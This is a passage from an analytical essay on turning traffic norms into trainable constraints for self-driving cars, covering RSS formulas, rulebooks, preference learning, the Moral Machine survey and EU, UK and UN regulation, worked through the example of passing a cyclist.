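Suppose a developer assumes the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4. If the car ahead brakes as hard as the formula allows, the rear car will hit it at about 33 km/h. Choosing 6 therefore means accepting the risk of a collision on days when the car can't brake that hard, in return for shorter gaps on all other days. The front car's braking involves a similar choice. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, it would need a gap of 39.75 metres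 when braking at 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulation to set the parameters.

If its assumptions hold, the model guarantees that the rear car won't hit the front car. The rear car must respond as the formula specifies as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room for it to return to a safe distance or stop. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to confirm that cars following the model in one lane don't collide. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_f.

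A second formula, for vehicles heading towards each other, adds up the distance each needs to react and stop. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², the minimum distance is about 70 metres. The gap between them shrinks by almost 95 metres while the automated car passes the cyclist. To keep the minimum distance until the automated car is back in its lane, the oncoming car would have to be about 165 metres away when the automated car pulls out.

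### Rulebooks

RSS doesn't determine what to do when the car can't keep every rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method for this that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule r gives an outcome x a violation score r(x), with 0 for full compliance, and the rulebook states which rules rank above which. Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x does.

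Because the method expects violations, its scores must be designed carefully. If the speed-limit rule assigns 0 for obeying and 1 for speeding, a car that has exceeded the limit once cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent over the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed.

Applied to the cyclist, suppose the solid line lasts another 40 seconds and a long gap in the oncoming traffic will open in ten. The rule against undue delay starts counting after 30 seconds. The violation scores in this invented example are:

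| Option | Missing distance to oncoming car | Missing clearance to cyclist | Time over the line | Undue delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow until the line ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 s |
| Squeeze past now | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross in the long gap | 0 | 0 | 3.4 s | 0 |
| Cross now in a short gap | 60 m | 0 | 3.4 s | 0 |

If the distance to oncoming cars ranks highest, crossing now is out. The order of the other three rules decides the rest:

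- Clearance, line, delay: the car follows.
- Clearance, delay, line: it crosses in the long gap.
- Line, delay, clearance: it squeezes past.

The car crosses the line only if avoiding undue delay ranks above obeying the marking. But if the delay rule applies after 45 seconds instead of 30, following breaks no rule and is the best choice under all three orders. The definition of "undue" can therefore matter as much as the ranking.

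Censi and colleagues give a similar example with an obstacle in the lane. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes the car pass close to the obstacle, and the opposite order makes it cross the lane boundary. Both orders treat being blocked as the worst outcome. That makes sense for an obstacle that will never move, but a car can wait behind a moving cyclist, and a developer who copied either order would be telling it not to.

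A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. If it doesn't rank the rules on crossing the line and on delay, neither following nor crossing in the long gap is better under the rulebook, and the developer can choose either. Censi and colleagues see this as useful freedom over details that nobody needs to specify, but here it would let the developer decide whether the car obeys the law.

### Planning and scoring with ranked rules

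Because a strict ranking lets even a tiny difference on a higher rule decide, Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands before comparing them. Their example has a broken-down vehicle in the lane, and ranks avoiding collisions above progress and progress above lane keeping. With two bands for collisions (including "none"), seven for progress and four for lane keeping, binary digits can hold the whole ranking in one number:

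32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane scores 5, from bands 0, 1 and 1. Staying in the lane without passing scores 20, from bands 0, 5 and 0. A collision adds at least 32, more than the worst scores on the other two rules combined, so a standard optimiser that minimises the total will follow the ranking. However, two violations in the same band count as equal. If one band covered every pass between 1 and 1.5 metres, a lower-priority rule could make the car pass at 1 metre rather than 1.5.

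Chang and colleagues also turn a ranking into a number. Each rule gets the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. With four strictly ranked rules the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others. The number doesn't reflect how seriously the car breaks each rule. They use it to search for simulated situations in which a driving program fails, and it could also be part of a reward.

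Chang and colleagues' default order places rules about the road's structure above "safety-enhancing" rules. Their examples suggest that keeping to the correct side belongs to the first group and clearance from pedestrians and cyclists to the second. If so, a car that had to choose between crossing the line and passing too close to a cyclist would stay inside the line and squeeze past. They offer the order only as a baseline for users to adapt. It matched about 81 percent of people's preferences between pairs of trajectories, but it could still give a bad result in a case like this one.

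### When a car may break the law

A rulebook lets a car break a rule whenever a higher-priority rule requires it, and making progress can be the higher-priority rule. The exceptional driving principles that D'Amato and colleagues developed at Stanford are stricter, allowing a car to break an explicit traffic rule only when a collision is imminent. This fits the duty of care that Gerdes defends, since the car has a duty to protect other people from harm but no duty to get its passenger somewhere by a particular time.

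The two approaches give the same result when there is danger. If the cyclist falls and the only clear space is across the line, both let the car cross, provided nobody is coming. They differ when an obstruction poses no danger. If a lorry has broken down in the lane, the centre line is solid, and the driver of an automated car could see 300 metres of empty road ahead, the car waits under the Stanford principles, perhaps for hours, but drives around the lorry under Halder and colleagues' ranking.

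The strict answer has some support in law. Ashton notes that a defence of necessity may be available to someone who had no choice but to break a law, but a car behind a lorry can lawfully stay there. Flexibility is also riskier for a fleet than for one driver, because a planner that wrongly treats a ban as pointless will repeat the mistake in every car.

Waiting also carries risk. Someone might run into the stationary car, and drivers behind it have two vehicles to overtake instead of one. These smaller risks aren't imminent collisions, so under the Stanford principles they never justify crossing the line, however long they last. That seems too strict for the lorry but about right for the cyclist, where the car is still moving and the line will end.

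Halder and colleagues propose a planner that considers breaking a traffic rule only after other planners have failed to find a trajectory that obeys every rule. A safety operator or an automated checker should then approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This procedure makes the exception visible, but the operator still needs a standard for approving it.

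A better solution is probably for lawmakers to write the exception into the rule. Formal languages can handle this. *From Specifications to Behavior* puts the exception for congested traffic into its overtaking rule, and according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), the Queensland work deals with exceptions by giving some rules priority over others. The British exception for cyclists riding below 10 mph, which is about 16 km/h, could become

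G (over line → (v_cyclist < 16 and oncoming gap ≥ 165 m when pulling out))

The 165 metres comes from the RSS calculation, not British law. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h is slightly too fast for this exception, so the car would have to wait, and an error of just over 2 km/h in the measured speed could change the result. The cut-off is awkwardly placed, but it is public and lawmakers can change it.

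### Checking what a controller ought to do

Temporal logic describes what happens, not what an agent ought to do. If "the car ought to keep clear" meant "the car always keeps clear", then a car that came too close would never have had the obligation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) therefore uses a logic of agency that separates what will happen, what the car can do, what it ensures and what it ought to ensure.

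In this logic, time branches into possible futures, and an action K is the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The agent "sees to it that" A is true if A holds in every future in K. Each future has a value, and an action is optimal if no other action is better whatever everyone else does. The agent α has an obligation to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A:

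K ⊆ |A| for every optimal K

where |A| is the set of futures in which A is true. Obligations therefore depend on the values that somebody assigned to the futures, much as a trained policy's behaviour depends on its reward.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into this logic and found that some apparently simple rules had odd consequences. One version of "do not take the right of way" implied that a car sliding into a junction must make everyone else give way to it, which it cannot do. They replaced this with an obligation not to proceed unless others have given way, plus a group obligation to let somebody go. They left out the rules on limited visibility and avoiding accidents because both were too vague to formalise.

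They mainly criticize a simplification in RSS. A car works out its proper response to each other vehicle separately and isn't responsible for what happens between two others. But a driver who brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind to brake and a third car to crash into the second. They read RSS as permitting a car not to refrain from facilitating such a crash. In the logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so on this reading RSS permits the car to facilitate accidents between others.

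The objection to RSS seems right, but the proof doesn't cover all the examples. To "see to" an accident in this logic, the car must choose an action that leads to the accident in every remaining future, whereas repeated braking only makes a crash more likely. The omitted rule about avoiding accidents might also forbid some of the behaviour in the examples, if it covers accidents between other people. The problem still arises for the car behind the cyclist. If it follows slowly for several minutes and a driver behind pulls into oncoming traffic to overtake them both, a check of each pair of vehicles may find nothing wrong with the car's driving.

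Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker, a program that searches all the behaviour a model allows, and applied it to a simplified highway controller with few states. The checker tests whether the controller has an obligation, not whether it will fulfil it. The controller had an obligation never to collide only in the state where the car had stayed off the highway, because in every other state another driver could hit it. In a second version, the other driver usually avoided collisions, and yielding had a high enough value to be the only optimal action when merging. The car then had an obligation not to collide in the next step. Changing the values so that not yielding was also optimal removed that obligation and gave the car permission to drive aggressively.

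This method could help engineers review a reward before training by showing which duties its values imply. In another test, making courteous driving the optimal choice removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early. An engineer could easily miss that side effect when adjusting the weights. However, the method needs an explicit model of states and actions, and its computing time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, so engineers can't apply it directly to a large neural network.

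### What a law-abiding car may still do

With the stronger braking rate, the RSS formula gives a minimum following distance of about 4.2 metres behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h. Many cyclists would find a car that close frightening, even though it satisfies the formula. Once a legal minimum of 1.5 metres becomes a constraint, a policy that gains time by passing closer will pass at exactly 1.5 metres, even if the cyclist is a wobbling child. A reward for robustness above zero could encourage the policy to leave more room, but someone would have to decide how much extra room is worth a longer wait.

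The law also gives little guidance on who should bear the remaining risk. Different lawful moments to pass may divide the danger differently between the cyclist and an oncoming driver, and the code doesn't specify which to choose.

Ranking collisions by legal fault can lead a car to hit a person to avoid damaging property. Censi and colleagues describe a rulebook that puts avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those that others cause. In their example, the car hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems reasonable. But in a strict ranking, the slightest collision for which the car is at fault outweighs the worst one caused by others. If a cyclist swerved into the car's path and the only escape was to scrape a parked van, the car would hit the cyclist, because it would be at fault only for hitting the van. The RSS rule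 on avoiding accidents wouldn't clearly prevent this, since it applies only when the car can avoid one accident without causing another.

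## Learning the norm from human judgements

Traffic law and risk formulas leave many choices open, such as how much extra room to give a child wobbling on a bicycle. Developers can try to learn the right choice from people by asking raters which of two trajectories is better, inferring from recordings what drivers refuse to do, or surveying the public about moral choices.

### Comparing pairs of trajectories

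People usually find it easier to say which of two passes is better than to score each one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model, a network that gives each trajectory a score r, to reproduce them. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose waiting behind the cyclist scores 1.5 and squeezing past scores 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts a 77 percent chance that a rater will prefer waiting. Training adjusts the scores until its predictions fit the raters' choices, and the driving policy then learns to get high scores.

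If both scores rose by 10, the prediction would stay at 77 percent, so the scores have no meaningful zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measurement. This is a serious problem for setting a constraint. Raters will prefer a pass at 60 centimetres to one at 30, and the model will score it higher, even if both are impermissible. To find a limit, developers also have to ask raters whether each pass is acceptable.

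*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula and warns that they often fail:

- Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single score determines them.
- Only the difference between two scores matters.
- The answers don't depend on who the rater is.

The single score allows trade-offs between considerations that constraints are meant to prevent. Pooling the raters also hides disagreement. If 60 percent of raters firmly want the car to wait and 40 percent firmly want it to pass, the model learns a score difference of about 0.4, the same as if every rater leaned slightly towards waiting.

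Developers also assume that a rater's answer won't change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this with 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some may have reconsidered, and others may have been tired. A developer who sees only the answers can't tell which, so doesn't know whether to train on the earlier answer or the later one.

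### Rubrics and automated raters

Waymo, the robotaxi company, used scores instead of comparisons for a dataset of rare driving situations. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters start each trajectory at 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several problems occur together. A trajectory needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

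But the rubric already contains a norm, because whoever wrote it decided how much each fault matters. Raters decide only what happened in each case. A rater who regards squeezing past the cyclist as a near miss deducts 2 points. A rater who regards waiting as inefficient and the braking as overcautious also deducts 2. Both manoeuvres then score 8 and count as safe.

The benchmark built on these ratings loses more detail. It gives a planner the full score of a rated trajectory if the planner's trajectory is close enough. For a car that starts at 50 km/h, close enough means within 1 metre sideways after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. If raters gave 10 to a pass with 1.5 metres of room, a pass with 0.6 metres could also score 10. Poutine, the top-scoring model that Xu, Lin and colleagues describe, used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning, so a tolerance meant for evaluation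 also shaped training.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) removes human raters from the training step. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, picks the best of 12 candidate trajectories. Pairing that trajectory with each of the others gives 11 pairs for direct preference optimisation. The planner scored 11.94 percent higher on the Waymo benchmark after this training, which suggests that the vision-language model's choices roughly match people's. However, the benchmark has a tolerance of a metre, so it can't show whether they match on passing distance.

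Who gives the feedback also matters. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses feedback to fit a car's driving to personal preferences. If the feedback comes from passengers, a cyclist has no say in whether a pass that the passenger enjoyed was acceptable.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues applied preference learning directly to crashes. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a collision, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Forty numbers describe each scenario, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The policy can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

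The correct answers come from a codebook. The "utilitarian" label is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians: keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Separately, two people from a college population with no training in ethics compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from their choices, and its score had a weight of 0.7 in the policy's reward, alongside a fixed safety reward with a weight of 0.3.

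| Policy | Agreement with the utilitarian labels |
|---|---|
| Always keep course | 30% of all scenarios |
| Always swerve left | 50% of all scenarios |
| Any policy that never swerves left | At most 50% of all scenarios |
| Trained with human feedback | 42.5% of test scenarios |
| Trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the policy accurately learned this preference. They cite omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Omission bias is well documented, so the raters may well have had it.

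The policy's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well, though. A reluctance to act should have reduced swerves in both directions, but the policy did swerve right and never swerved left, which was the most common correct action. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the full set, the policy got all 20 "left" scenarios wrong and 17 of the other 20 right. It would then have chosen well between keeping course and swerving right, and nearly all its errors would have come from never swerving left. Mbrice and colleagues say that the policy chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios, but these may mostly be the ones where it should have swerved left. It is also strange to count self-sacrifice as an error here, because the labels count only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passengers to spare more pedestrians would be correct.

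The reward model may simply have failed. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the behaviour to overfitting in the caption to one graph, meaning the model learned quirks of its examples, but in the main text they deny that it comes from a model failure. They had already updated the reward model five times less often to limit overfitting. On the published settings, that leaves about 20 updates with 32 pairs each, so the model may instead have learned too little about swerving left. The paper doesn't report how often the raters themselves preferred a left swerve or how well the reward model predicted comparisons it had not seen, both of which would help to settle this.

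The high score without human feedback shows that the policy could learn the labels from a suitable reward, but it doesn't explain why the policy did worse with the feedback. The two percentages may not be comparable. Each of the 40 test scenarios is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a single run through the test set can't produce a score of 90.3 percent.

The study's "Kantian" condition doesn't test moral learning, because the correct label is always to keep course. A policy that ignored the pedestrians would get a perfect score. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the condition only to check that the training software works. They also acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general.

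### Inferring constraints from what drivers avoid

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from how people drive instead of from their opinions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that a constraint forbids behaviour that would have earned the expert a high reward but that the expert chose to avoid. For example, if drivers could save 40 seconds by squeezing past a cyclist but never do, they are probably obeying a rule.

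The program needs recordings of safe driving and a reward that says what the drivers were trying to achieve. It first trains a policy on the reward alone. It then looks for the constraint that best separates this policy from the experts, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) writes as

ĉ = the c that maximises J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c)

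Here J(π, c) measures how much policy π enters the states that c forbids, π̂ is the trained policy and π_E is the experts' policy. The program retrains its policy under the new constraint and repeats the two steps. If the first policy passes cyclists at 0.5 metres and no recorded driver passes closer than 1.2 metres, the constraint should end up near 1.2 metres.

Unlike plain imitation, this produces an explicit limit that engineers can inspect and that other policies can use. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reward. If the reward counts only travel time, and drivers slow down on bends because their passengers feel sick, the program will infer a ban on fast cornering. Like imitation, the method can't discover a norm that the recorded drivers break.

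Most methods also assume that all drivers are of one type. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead sorts drivers into groups, learns separate reward weights for each, and looks for the constraints the groups share. This should keep a timid driver's habits from becoming a rule for everyone. But if aggressive drivers squeeze past cyclists and cautious ones don't, the method will presumably treat leaving room as a preference rather than a constraint.

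Even with perfect data, the program may learn something other than the rule the drivers had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* gives the example of a driver avoiding a tree. The program infers a set that includes both hitting the tree and every state from which the driver could no longer avoid hitting it. That set depends on the vehicle. A car doing 50 km/h behind a cyclist doing 18 km/h needs a gap of about 5 metres to slow to the cyclist's speed without a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s², but about 10 metres at 4 m/s². A limit learned from cars with good brakes could therefore be too loose for a loaded van.

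Some systems weaken the result further. *DRIVE* (2025) learns soft constraints from expert drivers, so its planner can still violate them if doing so saves enough time.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to survey the public is the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose between what would happen if the car stayed on course and what would happen if it swerved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

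Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. Weaker preferences favoured women, fit people and people of high social status. The strength of these preferences differed between three broad clusters of countries. The preference for the young conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. The researchers warned policymakers to expect a backlash if they go against the public on this, but did not say that policymakers should follow it.

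In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine game forced people to discriminate. In their own survey, 87.7 percent of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 percent did. They point out that a forced choice between Black and white pedestrians might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

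In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options used the word "kill" and the equal option didn't. A car that treats everyone equally could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Most players still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment.

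The two methods therefore agree better than the dispute suggests, though they still conflict on age. The sliders may have biased answers towards the original results, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices. The result for social status matters most for training. Players' choices favoured high-status people, but their slider settings didn't. A reward model trained on the choices would learn a bias that the same people rejected when asked directly.

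Researchers still use the original averages as a target. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's "alignment" by how close its preferences on the nine factors are to the human averages. All else equal, a model that ignored social status would score worse than one that copied the human bias. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), argue that no such benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. Philosophers use dilemmas to expose tensions between theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed answers. A score measures only how well a system matches the values of particular people, and researchers should identify those people.

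### Judgements about everyday traffic

Later surveys have used situations closer to ordinary driving. In a representative survey in Germany, 1,807 people positioned a self-driving car between two other road users. They knew that a collision was very unlikely, that the middle position made it least likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for fewer deaths if one happened. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the passenger.

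When the car on the other side held one person, participants gave a cyclist only marginally more room than they gave a motorist. Participants moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in that car rose. A policy trained on these answers might leave the cyclist less room whenever the oncoming car was full. But the survey made every collision fatal for everyone, so cyclists' greater vulnerability, the main reason for giving them extra room, did not apply.

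Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to judge stories about low-stakes situations, such as driving a child to school. The stories varied the driver's character, whether the driver kept the traffic rules and how the trip ended. All three factors affected the judgements, and participants' preferred ethical theory made no detectable difference to how they weighed these factors.

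Judgements that depend on the driver's character or the outcome would be hard to use as training labels. An automated car has no character in the ordinary sense, and it has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. If people condemn a close pass more strongly when the cyclist happens to fall, two identical passes get different labels because of luck. Developers could avoid this by hiding the outcome from raters and showing them the risk instead.

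### From what people do to what cars ought to do

More representative samples and better questions would fix some of these problems, but Kim and colleagues raise the more basic objection that facts about what people do or prefer can't by themselves establish what is right. Even if most drivers pass cyclists at 0.9 metres, it doesn't follow that a car may do the same. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "cars may do whatever most drivers do", which is itself a moral claim.

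Someone might supply the premise explicitly by saying that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but ask what justifies the premise. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and repeated their racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft shut Tay down even though it had copied people successfully.

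Restricting the data to people with good judgement doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for instance by favouring their own group, and that professional ethicists have biases too. Developers need a moral standard to pick out the good judges or clean the data, and taking that standard from the same data would be circular.

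The argument succeeds against anyone who treats a survey average as the correct answer. It doesn't show that Kim and colleagues' own principles are correct, and they don't try to prove that in the paper. Those principles need support, and philosophers commonly test principles against judgements about particular cases. So human judgements could still count as evidence, provided people can question them and give reasons for rejecting some.

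Kim and colleagues use observation to check "test propositions", the factual claims that must be true for an ethical principle to permit an action. In some places, for example, drivers on a main road expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap, and make room for them. Elsewhere, drivers don't expect this and it causes crashes. The principle of doing the most good applies in both places, but it permits pulling out this way only where drivers expect it. For the cyclist, developers would measure how often riders wobble or swerve when a car passes at one metre, instead of asking the public whether one metre is enough.

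### Principles as limits on public opinion

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, give the public a larger role. They start from a set of duties, such as minimising harm, and ask people about short scenarios in which the duties conflict. A program then extracts a general rule from the answers. In an invented driving version, the car waits instead of passing if

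Δ_cyclist ≥ 2, or (Δ_cyclist ≥ 1 and Δ_delay ≥ −1)

Each Δ is an integer measuring how much better waiting satisfies a duty than passing does. The car waits if waiting makes the cyclist much safer, or if it makes the cyclist somewhat safer and causes little delay. Anyone can read this rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a reward model.

The program searches for a rule that fits every example, so it needs one answer per scenario. If the public is split, someone has to choose one, presumably the majority's. Awad, Anderson and colleagues recognise that the public may be biased or poorly informed and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority. Cyclists are a minority on most roads, so if the duties can be traded against each other without limit, motorists' answers could determine how closely the car passes cyclists.

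A safer arrangement is to fix some limits first and let people's preferences decide only what remains. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can work. The program learns a reward from recorded driving, then adds hard constraints that engineers specify and that the recorded driving did not follow. When estimating an action's value, the program assumes that the car will also choose only allowed actions later. The policy can therefore plan around the limits, which it would not learn to do from a filter added after training. In a traffic simulator, the program learned to change lanes competently from data equivalent to 30 minutes of driving.

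The engineers could require the car to give the cyclist 1.5 metres of room and to pass only when there is a safe gap in oncoming traffic, and forbid it from distinguishing between people by age or social status. They could then use preferences learned from people to determine whether the car passes at the first safe opportunity or waits for a longer gap.

Kim and colleagues warn that anyone who combines principles and learning has to ask what is left for the machine to learn. If moral questions remain, the machine is again inferring what ought to be done from what people think or do, which is the "is"/"ought" problem. If every remaining option is permissible, public preference is a reasonable way to choose, because nobody has to prove that the popular option is right. This works only if the engineers' limits rule out everything impermissible. If they limit how closely the car may pass but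 forget how closely it may follow, the car will learn its following distance from people who tailgate.

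## Who decides the norms and their numerical values

To write a trainable constraint, someone has to choose a norm in words, a quantity to measure, a threshold, weights for any remaining trade-offs, and a list of exceptions. For the car behind the cyclist, the norm might be "leave enough room", the quantity the gap between mirror and handlebar, and the threshold 1.5 metres. The weights might include one for each minute of delay, and the exceptions might let the car cross the line to get around a fallen rider. Officials usually write the norm and leave most of the rest to engineers.

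The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are a good example. This is how their performance requirements apply to passing the cyclist:

| Part | What the rules contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | "maintain appropriate distances from other road users" | Whether frightening the cyclist counts |
| Quantity | Control of forward and sideways motion | Where to measure the gap, and how speed affects it |
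| Threshold | None | Which distance is "appropriate" |
| Weights | "Highest priority" for human life; avoid disrupting traffic | How much delay a lower risk is worth |
| Exceptions | None to the duty to obey national traffic rules | What to do if obeying them is dangerous |

The literal meaning of "highest priority" is a strict ranking, under which the car would never pass anyone. The requirements include some numerical limits on motion, but these cover vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers (2.4 m/s² of combined acceleration) and controlled stops after a failure or at the edge of the car's permitted conditions (normally no more than 4 m/s² of braking). The European Union amended the rules in 2026 but kept these requirements as the specification.

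National traffic law sometimes supplies the missing number. Under the British Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more space at higher speeds. Since 50 km/h is just over 30 mph, an engineer still has to decide how much more space a car should leave at that speed.

### Rules for unavoidable crashes

Some of the most computable norms concern rare crashes. In 2017, a German government ethics commission declared that in unavoidable accidents any distinction by personal features such as age or gender is "strictly prohibited". Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law contains a similar ban, and the EU rules forbid "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to human life is unavoidable.

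A program could check a hand-written planner for this by changing a pedestrian's recorded age and seeing whether the trajectory changes. But the EU rules also require the car's avoidance strategy to take account of road users' vulnerability. The two provisions are compatible if vulnerability means only having no vehicle body around you. If it also includes frailty, they conflict when the road user is an 80-year-old cyclist. The engineer has to choose between these interpretations.

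Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment either. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may underrepresent some groups. So a car that ignores age might still brake later for a child than for an adult. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this unequal treatment is acceptable.

The German commission's rule on numbers of victims is harder to turn into a formula. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". A cost function that sums everyone's risk reduces injuries by trading one person's risk against another's, so it is unclear whether the rule permits such a function.

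Formalising a norm can also change it. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) starts from the German ethics commission's principle that a car must damage property rather than kill a person. It then counts how many people each action is guaranteed to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum, and requires the car to choose an action for which this number is 0. If four actions kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2, so the car must choose the first or the third. But a rule about people and property doesn't settle a choice between five deaths and seven. The formula requires the car to minimise deaths, which the commission said only might be justifiable.

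The EU rules also forbid ranking human life outside the vehicle below human life inside it. In a cost function, this means the weight on outsiders' risk must be at least as large as the weight on passengers' risk. Suppose an emergency swerve would lower a cyclist's risk of death by 0.02 and raise the passenger's by 0.03. With equal weights, the car stays on course. If the cyclist's risk counts double, it swerves. Both weightings comply, so the rule sets a minimum for the weight on outsiders' risk but not its exact value.

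Two texts on ethics specify even less. In 2020, a European Commission expert group made 20 recommendations, including one to "redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users". To put this into numbers, an engineer would have to decide whether to equalise risk per hour or per kilometre. If a cyclist riding at 18 km/h and a motorist driving at 50 km/h have the same risk per hour, the cyclist's risk per kilometre is 2.8 times the motorist's. The 2023 standard ISO 39003 gives guidance on ethical considerations in designing a vehicle's decision-making. It doesn't prescribe what the vehicle should decide, so it contains no thresholds.

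### The careful and competent driver

For everyday driving, lawmakers compare the vehicle with a good human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally". It also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

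Neither regime is fully in force. UN News reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent one of them, draft Regulation No. 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. A parallel regulation covers countries under a different agreement, including the United States. Each of those countries considers whether to adopt all or part of it (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

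The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft safety principles in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework to be in place by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

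No program can compute "careful and competent" as written. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they determine what a careful and competent driver would do. They may use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no single approach is presumed better. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were still revising the guidance in September 2026. National authorities have their own versions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard for automated lane keeping based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have adapted the framework that their own driving examiners use.

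Even if everyone agrees on which drivers to use as a model, someone must decide how to turn their driving into a numerical limit. Suppose a manufacturer records careful drivers passing cyclists. Half leave at least 1.6 metres, and 95 percent leave at least 1.2 metres. The manufacturer could set the limit at either distance and say that it came from careful drivers. With the lower limit, a car that saves time by passing closer would leave 1.2 metres every time, although only one careful driver in twenty passes that closely.

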